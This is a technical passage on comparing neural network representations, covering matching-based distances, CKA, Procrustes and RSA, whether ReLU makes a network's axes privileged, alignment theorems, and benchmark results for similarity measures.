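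In the example with X, Y and Z, each unit in X has a mass of 1/3, but its copy in Z has room for only 1/6. The other 1/6 has to go to copies of Y's units, with which it has a correlation of 0. The score between X and Z is therefore 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. Y also scores 0.5 with Z, and X and Y score 0 with each other. The corresponding distances are 1, 1 and about 1.41, which satisfy the triangle inequality. Converting the semi-matching scores in the same way would put X and Y at a distance of 0 from Z but about 1.41 from each other.

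Soft-matching distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality because it is a Wasserstein distance, a standard distance between probability distributions. It represents each population as a distribution of tuning curves, so it depends on the proportion of units with each kind of tuning, not on the total number of units. Duplicating every unit in a network therefore leaves its distance to every other network unchanged.

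When the two populations are the same size, the best plan doesn't need to split any mass. The objective is linear in the plan, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the polytope of allowed plans. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, these corners are the permutation matrices scaled by 1/N. Soft matching is then the same as one-to-one matching, except that the distance is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt N$. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes soft matching as a symmetric generalisation of semi-matching. But with equal sizes it still has to pair the sixth face unit with an unsuitable partner, as one-to-one matching does.

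Papers also calculate two different scores from the transport plan. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), explain the formula above as an expected correlation. If T gives the probability of drawing each pair of units, the score is the average correlation of the pairs drawn. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) instead uses the plan to predict each unit's responses from a weighted sum of its partners' responses, then correlates the predicted and actual responses.

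The two scores can differ. Suppose each unit in X exchanges half its mass with its copy in Z and half with a single uncorrelated unit. Predicting X from Z mixes the right tuning curve equally with an irrelevant one, and the result correlates with the real responses at 0.71 rather than 0.5. Predicting Z from X gives an average correlation of 0.5, because X predicts half of Z's units perfectly and the other half not at all. So the prediction score depends on the direction, even though the plan doesn't.

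### Partial soft matching

Soft matching makes every unit take part, including noisy voxels, silent neurons and units with no counterpart in the other system. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) remove this requirement in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*. Their plan moves exactly a fraction s of the total mass, so each unit can send or receive less than its full share, or nothing. Among the plans that meet this constraint, the measure uses the one with the least total mismatch between paired units.

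Suppose two systems have four units each. Three pairs match perfectly, and the fourth unit in each system is unrelated to everything. Let the distance between two units be 1 minus their correlation. Soft matching has to pair the two unrelated units, which gives a total distance of 0.25. Leaving out a tenth of the mass reduces the total to 0.15, and leaving out a quarter or more reduces it to zero. A graph of the total distance against the fraction left out therefore falls steadily to an *elbow* at one quarter and is flat after that.

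Kapoor and colleagues choose s by calculating the cost at evenly spaced values of s and finding the elbow, where the slope changes most sharply. This rule performed well in their simulations and on fMRI data, but it can fail if the curve is smooth and has no clear elbow. A common sign of failure is a chosen value at one end of the range. They recommend looking at the curve and, if it is uninformative, reporting the area under it instead.

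Scores computed with different values of s aren't directly comparable. Leaving out more mass never lowers the average correlation of what remains, so a researcher could raise the score by discarding more units. The correlation form also has to be divided by s to give an average, because the entries of the plan add up to s instead of 1.

Partial soft matching is symmetric and allows unequal sizes, but it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, with s = 0.5, each unit in X or Y can send a mass of 1/6 to its copy in Z and leave the rest unmatched. As in semi-matching, X and Y are then both at a distance of zero from Z, even though they are unrelated to each other. Kapoor and colleagues point to newer versions of partial transport that do satisfy the triangle inequality, which could be useful for clustering.

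The last column of this table refers to the distance form of each measure:

| Measure | Allows unequal sizes | Symmetric | Satisfies the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | No | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-matching | Yes | No | No |
| Soft matching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partial soft matching | Yes | Yes | No |

### A 45-degree rotation

The smallest case that separates matching measures from CKA needs only two units and four stimuli. Let the first system's tuning curves be $x_1=(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2=(0,0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The first unit distinguishes stimulus 1 from stimulus 2, and the second distinguishes stimulus 3 from stimulus 4. Rotating the system by 45 degrees gives

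$$y_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

| Stimulus | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each new unit responds to all four stimuli. Since this is a rotation, $XX^\top=YY^\top$, so linear CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0. The correlations between units are:

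| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| $x_2$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs $x_1$ with $y_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_2$, for an average of 0.71. The other pairing averages 0. Semi-matching and soft matching also give 0.71.

The score can fall far below 0.71 in larger populations. For 1,024 uncorrelated units with equal variance, there is a rotation that gives every new unit a correlation of about 0.03 or −0.03 with every old one, but CKA would still be 1.

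Khosla and Williams illustrate the difference with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Many of the 64 filters in its first layer detect edges. Randomly rotating the filter weights, which is equivalent to rotating the layer's responses before the nonlinear function, leaves hardly any recognisable edge detectors. The original and rotated layers are equivalent under CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance, but differ under soft-matching distance.

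### Comparing one-to-one distance with Procrustes distance

The best permutation never fits better than the best orthogonal transformation, because every permutation is itself orthogonal. To prove that it is, take any permutation matrix P. Entry (i, j) of $P^\top P$ is the inner product of columns i and j of P. Each column contains a single one, in a different row from every other column's, so the entry is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Therefore $P^\top P=I$, and P is orthogonal. So for two systems of the same size, one-to-one distance is never smaller than Procrustes distance:

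$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F\;\le\;\min_{P}\lVert X-YP\rVert_F .$$

In the 45-degree example, with each response matrix scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, the two distances are 0 and 0.77.

The comparison works only if both distances use the same normalisation. Procrustes distance usually scales each response matrix as a whole, whereas correlation in effect scales every unit separately, so that a weak unit counts as much as a strong one. Scaling units separately changes the geometry. For example, if one system has the same tuning curves $x_1$ and $x_2$ as before and a second has $3x_1$ and $x_2$, each unit correlates perfectly with its partner. The one-to-one correlation is therefore 1, and the distance between the separately scaled tuning curves is 0. But the first two stimuli are three times as far apart as the last two in the second system, while the two distances are equal in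 the first. Linear CKA falls to 0.78, and Procrustes distance is 0.46.

These numbers are consistent with the inequality, even though the units appear to match better than the geometry does, because the one-to-one distance is also 0.46 with the whole-matrix scaling. Networks with perfectly correlated units can therefore have different geometries if the units differ in strength.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure unaffected by both rotation and separate scaling of each axis is unaffected by every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition breaks any such map into a rotation, a separate scaling of each axis and another rotation. Such a measure has the problem described earlier for CCA. Correlation-based matching is unaffected by the scale of each unit's activity but avoids this problem because it is affected by rotation.

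### Matches that arise by chance

Searching for the best partner among many candidates produces high correlations even between unrelated units. The correlation between two unrelated units over M stimuli varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, which is 0.1 for 100 stimuli. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 unrelated units correlates with a target unit at about 0.3. Semi-matching would therefore give two unrelated populations an average score of about 0.3, and one-to-one matching would give only slightly less.

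Using more stimuli greatly reduces the best correlation expected by chance, to about 0.03 with 10,000 stimuli. Adding candidate units raises it slowly, to a little under 0.4 with 10,000 unrelated units and 100 stimuli. These figures assume that the stimuli are independent. Neighbouring positions in an image and successive frames of a film are not independent, so they count as fewer stimuli than their actual number.

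Finding the matches with one set of stimuli and scoring them with another keeps chance matches from inflating the score, because a pair that matched only by chance has an expected correlation of zero on new stimuli. Shah and Khosla, for example, test their transport plans on a held-out 20% of the data.

A second problem, which held-out stimuli don't solve, is that units can correlate just because many of them respond to the same feature. Suppose most units in two vision networks respond partly to brightness. A unit in one network will then have a real and repeatable correlation with many units in the other, and with many random mixtures of those units. A high held-out score would show that the populations share information about brightness, but not that their axes correspond.

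For that, researchers need to compare the match with one to a rotated copy. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied language models that differed in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, using 100 million tokens of text. They repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations in the second model by a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation. Subtracting the second result from the first, and averaging over four other models, gives the neuron's *excess correlation*:

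$$\text{excess}_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\,\mathrm{corr}(v_i,v_j^{(m)})-\max_{j}\,\mathrm{corr}(v_i,\tilde v_j^{(m)})\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ holds the activations of neuron i, $v_j^{(m)}$ those of neuron j in model m, and $\tilde v_j^{(m)}$ those of unit j in the rotated copy. The text sample is large enough to make chance matches from limited data negligible, so the baseline mainly reflects the similarity the models would show if their axes were arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, but say that no threshold has a principled justification. The rotation test makes a similar comparison for whole populations, rotating the axes gradually.

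### Signed or absolute correlation

If one unit's response rises exactly when another's falls, their correlation is −1. They are the worst possible match under signed correlation but a perfect match under absolute correlation. Li and colleagues, Khosla and Williams, Gurnee and colleagues, and Kapoor and colleagues all use signed correlation.

The sign matters if the next step in the network replaces negative values with zero. A unit that is positive for faces and negative for everything else will then pass on only its response to faces, while the same unit with its sign flipped will pass on only its response to everything else. Firing rates can't be negative either, so a neuron that fires for faces is not interchangeable with one that stops firing for them.

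Other units have no such preferred direction. A dimension of a transformer's residual stream can be positive or negative, and flipping the signs of the weights that read it can cancel a change in its sign. Klabunde and colleagues give two representations that differ only in sign as an intuitive example of equivalence. Absolute correlation makes more sense in such cases.

The choice between signed and absolute correlations can change the result completely. Rotating $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 90 degrees instead of 45 gives $y_1=x_2$ and $y_2=-x_1$, so each system contains the same two tuning curves, apart from one sign. The best one-to-one matching has an average absolute correlation of 1, but its average signed correlation is 0 because one pair has a correlation of 1 and the other −1. Khosla and Williams describe their soft-matching correlation score as running from 0 to 1, but it can be negative.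 For example, two systems with a single unit each and exactly opposite responses score −1.

Permutations combined with sign changes are also orthogonal, and they meet the conditions that *Generalized Shape Metrics* gives for a true metric. A one-to-one distance that ignores sign therefore satisfies the triangle inequality, and it always lies between Procrustes distance and ordinary one-to-one distance. Ignoring sign also raises the chance level slightly, because each candidate unit can match with either sign. With 100 stimuli, the best absolute correlation among 1,000 unrelated units is about as high as the best signed correlation among 2,000.

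### What each measure ignores

The table below assumes that the researcher has centred every unit's responses and scaled each response matrix as a whole. All the measures are then unaffected by changes in a unit's baseline or in the overall strength of a population's responses. "Matching by correlation" covers the one-to-one, semi-matching, soft and partial soft versions.

| Measure | Reordering units | Reversing one unit's sign | Scaling units separately | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
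|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one or soft-matching distance | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Matching by signed correlation | Yes | No | Yes, if the factors are positive | No | No |
| Matching by absolute correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
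| RSA with correlation distance | Yes | No | No | Only if it preserves the all-ones direction, up to sign | No |
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | In the predictor only | Yes | In the predictor only |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

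## Mathematical arguments about whether the axes should matter

Ignoring rotation is easiest to justify if a network could just as well have learned any rotated version of its representation. A short proof shows that this is true of linear networks. Most other networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which rules out most rotations.

### Linear networks and gradient descent

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start with a network that has two weight matrices and no nonlinear function. It multiplies an input x, written as a column of numbers, by $W_1$ to get the hidden layer's responses, and multiplies those by $W_2$ to get the output. For any orthogonal matrix Q,

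$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^\top)(QW_1x).$$

The right-hand side describes a network with a rotated hidden layer and a second weight matrix that undoes the rotation, so it gives the same output as the original network for every input. A single hidden neuron could therefore represent any feature without changing what the network computes.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, does not favour any of these equivalent networks over the others. Suppose a fixed rotation Q is applied to a layer's responses h before the next weight matrix W. Starting from $WQ^\top$ instead of W cancels the rotation, because $(WQ^\top)(Qh)=Wh$. Without the rotation, the gradient for W is $\delta h^\top$, where δ is the gradient of the error with respect to Wh. With it, δ is unchanged and the gradient becomes $\delta h^\top Q^\top$.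 The updated weights are then the ordinary updated weights times $Q^\top$, so the rotation still cancels, and the same holds after every later step. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives this proof for networks with a fully connected input layer.

If the starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero, the rotated weights $WQ^\top$ are exactly as likely as $W$, so training with or without the rotation gives the same distribution of runs. Stretching $h$ would change the runs, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. This is one reason Kornblith and colleagues want a measure to ignore rotations but not all invertible linear maps. The symmetry also depends on the training method. The popular optimiser Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and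 *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam preserves the symmetry only for reorderings and sign changes.

In a linear network, the argument applies to the weights on both sides of the hidden layer. The pair $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^\top$ is as likely a starting point as $W_1$ and $W_2$, so gradient descent is as likely to end with a rotated hidden layer as with the original one, which makes the axes arbitrary.

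In a nonlinear network, the argument applies only to the weights that take the layer's output as input. The earlier layers produce h as usual, and Q rotates it afterwards. The argument shows that the next layer would learn equally well from a rotated representation, but not that training would produce one.

### Very wide networks

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, give an argument for comparing representations up to rotation that allows for nonlinear functions. They model each neuron's incoming weights as an independent draw from a probability distribution shared by all networks trained on a given task. Two such networks contain different neurons. But the inner product between a layer's responses to two inputs, divided by the number of neurons, is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches the same value in both networks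 as they get wider. Because this holds for every pair of inputs, the two networks' responses converge up to a rotation.

For a single hidden layer of N neurons, the expected squared error in the table shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. After the best rotation, the responses themselves approach their limit more slowly. Neither rate depends on the input dimension. In deeper layers, the weights have to rotate along with the responses they receive. Guth and colleagues prove that the result still holds if these rotations are the only dependence between layers.

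Reordering the neurons also brings two such networks together as they widen, but much more slowly when the input has many dimensions. One-to-one matching needs each neuron to have a close match in the other network. When N neurons are drawn in D dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/D}$, so halving it takes $2^D$ times as many neurons, or about a thousand times as many if D is 10. Guth and colleagues conclude that permutations can't capture the variation between networks. When the weights follow a normal distribution, Guth and colleagues regard the distribution's main directions as the learned features and the individual neurons as random.

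The axes aren't arbitrary in this model, even though the neurons are random. Both networks' tuning curves come from the same distribution, and a rotation would usually produce curves that don't belong to it. For example, if the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, no neuron has a negative response, but a rotated layer would have many. Soft-matching distance compares distributions of tuning curves, so it should also fall to zero as the networks widen, though slowly. The model can explain why networks of ordinary width match better in geometry than unit by unit, but it doesn't predict that a rotation test would find no preferred axes.

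To test the model, Guth and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and on the much larger ImageNet. The responses converged after rotation across a 64-fold range of widths. For one design with fixed spatial filters, the researchers also drew new weights from normal distributions fitted to the trained ones. The resulting networks, if wide enough, classified CIFAR-10 images about as well as the trained networks. But Guth and colleagues think normal distributions are too simple for harder tasks at practical widths, and they leave open whether gradient descent preserves the relation between layers that the proof assumes.

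### What ReLU does to a rotation

ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its effect depends on where the axes are. Take two units with inputs z = (1, −1) and a rotation of 45 degrees:

| Order of operations | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then apply ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Apply ReLU, then rotate | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The next layer can't always undo the rotation's effect. The input (0, −2) rotates to (1.41, −1.41), which ReLU also turns into (1.41, 0), so the next layer can't tell it apart from the first input. Without the rotation it could, because ReLU gives (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 0) for the second. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) states that, in general, if a random rotation is applied before ReLU, then with probability 1 no change to the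 next weight matrix cancels its effect on all inputs. Retraining the later layers doesn't fully restore accuracy either.

If a layer's responses are rotated after ReLU, the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. But the layer generally can't produce the rotated responses. For example, rotating (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), and ReLU never outputs a negative number. CKA and Procrustes distance ignore rotations, so they treat a ReLU layer's representation as equivalent to ones that no ReLU layer could produce. This makes sense for studying what information the next layer can read, but not for studying which representations training might have produced.

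### The symmetries that remain

Godfrey and colleagues work out which linear changes before a nonlinear function σ are equivalent to a linear change after it. These are the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies

$$\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for all } z.$$

Multiplying the next weight matrix by the inverse of B then keeps the network's output the same. For ReLU, A can only reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. Scaling works because tripling a unit's input triples its output, but reversing the sign would make ReLU keep the half of the unit's range that it used to discard. With a sigmoid function, which maps its input to between 0 and 1, A can only reorder the units. With no nonlinear function, A can be any invertible matrix.

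The linear changes that ReLU allows, reordering units and scaling each by a positive factor, are exactly those that matching by signed correlation ignores. CKA and Procrustes distance fit a ReLU layer less well because they ignore rotations, which ReLU doesn't allow, and respond when units are scaled separately. In an earlier example, tripling the responses of one of two units lowered linear CKA from 1 to 0.78, but in a ReLU network, dividing that unit's outgoing weights by three would leave the output unchanged.

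Godfrey and colleagues also tested how much of the difference between trained networks these symmetries explain. They joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another trained from different initial weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one of the layers they tried. With an unrestricted linear connecting layer, accuracy barely fell. Reordering and scaling therefore account for much of the difference between the networks, but not all of it.

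In another experiment, they counted the units that respond to a concept a person can name. Rotating the output of the blocks in ResNet-50, an image classifier, reduced the count. Rotation didn't reduce it in a version without ReLU at that point, though that version had far fewer such units to begin with. This supports the idea that ReLU makes the axes special.

None of this shows that separately trained networks learn the same units. A network can depend heavily on its own axes even if another training run produces different ones.

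### When linear alignment forces units to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that under certain conditions two networks must share their units. Their theorem concerns the inputs to a layer's nonlinear function, written $z^A$ in network A and $z^B$ in network B.

The networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant, predicts one from the other without losing information:

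$$z^B=Tz^A+a .$$

This relation is looser than rotation, since T can also stretch and shear. A and B are *strongly aligned* if each unit of A also has its own counterpart in B, whose value is always a fixed non-zero multiple of that unit's value.

A ReLU unit is *used* if its value before the ReLU is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if it has a non-zero weight in the next layer. The theorem also requires that no two used units switch on and off at the same boundary. Under these conditions, if A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit in the earlier layer of A has its own counterpart in B.

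The proof uses the kinks that ReLU creates. As a unit's value $z_j$ passes through zero, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of the next layer's values therefore jumps too, by an amount proportional to the unit's outgoing weights. Weak alignment at the next layer means that B's values there are an affine function of A's. An affine map that loses no information sends every non-zero jump in slope to another non-zero jump, so it can't remove a kink, and it can't create one either. The next layer of B must therefore have its kinks at the same inputs as the next layer of A.

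But B's kinks occur where B's units pass through zero. Weak alignment at the earlier layer makes the value of each of those units an affine function of $z^A$, so it is zero along a flat surface. Each surface $z_j=0$ must therefore coincide with the zero surface of some unit in B. Two affine functions with the same zero surface are multiples of each other, so the two units are counterparts.

Network A's two units switch at $z_1=0$ and $z_2=0$. If B's units are rotated by 45 degrees, to $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$, they switch along the two diagonals. No affine map can move kinks from the diagonals to the axes, so the networks can be weakly aligned at this layer but not at the next.

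The multiple can be negative, so a counterpart may respond in the opposite direction. Absolute correlation would count this as a match, but signed correlation wouldn't. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar theorem for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, using the curvature each unit adds instead of a kink.

They also give a lower bound on the share of units that match. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the same general design can reach the required accuracy, and let $N_A$ be the number of units in A's layer. Then

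$$\text{share of A's units with a counterpart}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{N_A}.$$

If a task needs at least 600 used units in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% must match. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is. In their summary of the theorem, hard tasks cause privileged axes.

### Approximate alignment and zippering

Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Let $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ be the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and score each match between units from 0 to 1. The share of units that match with a score of at least θ is then at least

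$$\frac{m}{N_A}-\frac{(\lVert W\rVert\,\omega_1+\omega_2)^2}{\kappa^2N_A},$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the most that B's weights between the two layers can stretch a vector. The constant κ depends on θ and on the family of networks. As the errors go to zero, so does the second term. But the proof shows only that κ is positive, and Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate it. If κ is small, the bound is below zero for any error that occurs in practice. A linear fit that explains 80% of the variance therefore doesn't yet translate into a number of matched units.

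The *zippering* theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. It applies to *minimal* networks, in which every unit has an effect on the next layer that no other unit could have. Weak alignment at the final layer then implies strong alignment one layer earlier, and the same argument repeats for each earlier layer. The exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce one with probability zero.

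In the approximate version of this theorem, errors can multiply at each step back. If e is the error at the final layer, and each layer ℓ on the way back magnifies the error by at most $L_\ell$, the share of matched units in a layer of N units is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2N}.$$

When N is 1,000, θ is 0.9, and the error can triple at each of five steps, the bound is above zero only if $e^2$ is below about 0.00017.

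The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in AlexNet-like networks with different starting weights. At each layer, a linear map predicted one network from another much better before the nonlinear function than after it. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that the networks make real use of their nonlinear functions. But if every unit's activation before ReLU were a positive multiple of some unit's activation in the other network, ReLU would preserve the match, and the linear fit would be just as good afterwards. The drop therefore also suggests that many units in these networks have no close counterpart.

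### Do the assumptions hold?

Nobody has measured m for a realistic task. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be a moderate or large share of the layer's width in many trained networks, because performance keeps improving as models get larger, which suggests that the extra capacity is used. They propose estimating m by removing units or by retraining narrower networks. Because of how m is defined, if a layer half as wide could do the task equally well, the theorem guarantees counterparts for at most half the units.

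Weak alignment is also hard to establish, because the theorem requires it over a continuous region of inputs and experimenters test only a finite set of stimuli. With fewer stimuli than units, a perfect linear fit is often guaranteed regardless of how the networks are related.

Minimality rules out redundancy, so even two identical neurons violate it. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because such brains use less energy, but leave this for future work. They also leave open whether training steers networks towards the exceptional cases, though they see no immediate reason why it would.

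They nevertheless conclude that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot", because on hard tasks, representations that are similar in a loose sense must also be similar in a strict sense. This follows only where the conditions hold, and checking whether the predicted matches exist requires a measure that is sensitive to rotation.

Even perfect counterparts don't make the measures agree. Suppose A has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and B has nine copies of the first and one copy of the second:

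| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, in either direction | 1 |
| Semi-matching, in either direction | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 |
| Soft matching | 0.60 |

Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge the problem for RSA and CKA. Building on *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), they split the table of similarities between stimuli into a core that reflects the task and a remainder that comes from redundancies such as copied units. They propose removing the remainder before comparing networks. Without that correction, the measures agree only moderately in practice. In a comparison of many models with brain data by Soni and colleagues (2024), which Yamins and Nayebi cite, the scores from regularised linear regression, RSA and CKA had pairwise correlations of 0.64 to 0.73.

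### Why the residual stream is different

The layers of a transformer read from the residual stream through weight matrices, and no nonlinear function acts on the stream's dimensions one at a time. Nothing therefore produces a kink where a single dimension passes through zero, so the proof, which starts from such a kink, doesn't apply to the residual stream.

Yamins and Nayebi show that the conclusion fails too. If we ignore the normalisation steps, we can multiply everything that enters the stream by any invertible matrix R, and have every component that reads from the stream apply $R^{-1}$ first, without changing the output. The old and new networks are perfectly weakly aligned at every layer, but for a typical R no dimension of one stream is a multiple of any dimension of the other.

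The theorem does apply inside the layers. A transformer's feed-forward blocks contain hidden neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, and these can have counterparts like the units of an ordinary network. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, can match as wholes if each head has a function that no other head duplicates and that is not split across several heads. Two matching heads attend to the same tokens and produce equivalent outputs. The coordinates inside a head remain arbitrary, because where it attends depends on the product $W_QW_K^\top$ of two weight matrices, and replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QR$ and $W_K$ with $W_KR^{-\top}$ leaves that product unchanged.

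Two transformers could therefore have the same feed-forward neurons even if a matching test finds no match between the axes of their residual streams. Yamins and Nayebi offer this to explain a negative result that Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) reported for vision transformers. But the proof shows only that the residual axes need not be privileged, and something else, such as the optimiser, could still make them so.

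### Changes that leave the function alone

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, proposes that researchers should interpret a statistic as a property of the function a model computes only if the statistic has the same value for every choice of hidden coordinates that leaves the function unchanged.

How freely the axes of the residual stream can be chosen depends on the normalisation. RMSNorm divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change, so any rotation is possible once the next weights have absorbed the scaling factor for each dimension. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean across dimensions, so it allows only rotations that preserve the all-ones direction. This is essentially the same condition as for RSA with correlation distance.

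Karasan applies the test to a method for counting the important principal components of a representation. The method shuffles each unit's responses across stimuli and keeps the components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce. Suppose one of two units has a variance of 4 and the other is silent. Shuffling leaves the variance at 4, so the method counts no components. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit has a variance of 2. The largest component still has a variance of 4, but the shuffled data give about 2, so the method counts one component.

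The same thing happens in language models. Karasan used the method as part of a score for whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Across five models, changing coordinates without changing the model's function reversed a median of 26% of the yes-or-no decisions. Repeating the shuffling with different random numbers, without changing coordinates, reversed none of 1,200 decisions. Scores that are unaffected by rotation stayed the same and separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about as well as Karasan's score did.

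By this standard, the right measure depends on where in the network the units are:

| Representation | Linear changes that preserve the function | Measures that ignore all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of a linear network | Any invertible linear map | CCA |
| Hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering and separate positive scaling of units | Matching by signed correlation, CCA |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation | Linear CKA, Procrustes distance, RSA with Euclidean distance, linear regression, CCA |
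| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations that preserve the all-ones direction | The measures for RMSNorm, and RSA with correlation distance |

CCA appears in every row, but it can't distinguish between representations when there are at least as many units as stimuli.

Karasan's test applies only to claims about a model's function. A researcher who wants to know whether separate training runs converge to the same axes needs a measure that is sensitive to rotation, even in the residual stream.

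## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can work out mathematically which differences each measure ignores, but not which measure gives sensible answers on trained networks. They test that by checking whether a measure recovers the relationship between systems when that relationship is already known.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues used such a test when they introduced CKA. They trained several networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights, then checked whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA identified the corresponding layer better than CCA and two of its variants did. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) cites this result in favour of CKA.

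A measure that succeeds on one task may not succeed on others. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that covers six tests, 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets. Two of the tests use networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three tests use groups of networks trained in different ways, such as with randomised labels, with artificial shortcuts that give away the label, or with altered copies of the training data (augmentation). A measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether a measure rates two layers of a network as less similar the further apart they are.

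These are the results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. In the other three, a score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separated.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | One-to-one matching by correlation | Semi-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
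| Difference in predictions | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Randomised labels | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Distance between layers | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In ResNet-18, semi-matching tracked differences in predictions better than any of the other 23 measures, but both matching measures almost completely failed to order the layers. In the language model BERT, one-to-one matching ordered the layers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. This is probably because BERT's layers all add to the same residual stream, so a dimension can keep its role from one layer to the next, whereas ResNet-18 changes its number of channels several times.

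For separately trained BERT models, both versions of unit matching had a correlation of −0.01 with differences in predictions, compared with 0.48 for CKA and 0.44 for RSA. This fits the argument that there is no particular reason for the axes of two residual streams to correspond.

No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs, such as webs of citations. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which used the same benchmark to test new measures, also says that performance depends heavily on the task. The 24 measures don't include soft matching. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, so two networks in the same group may have different representations. A low score can therefore result from a wrong assumption in the test rather than a fault in the measure.

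### Stimuli that make different networks look alike

RSA can give a high score to two networks that rely on completely different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed this with the image classifier VGG-16 in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one copy on ordinary photographs in ten classes, including planes, ships, cats and dogs. They trained another on the same photographs with one pixel changed in each, at a position that indicated the class. The second copy learned to rely on that pixel alone, so it classified images perfectly with the pixel but performed near chance without it.

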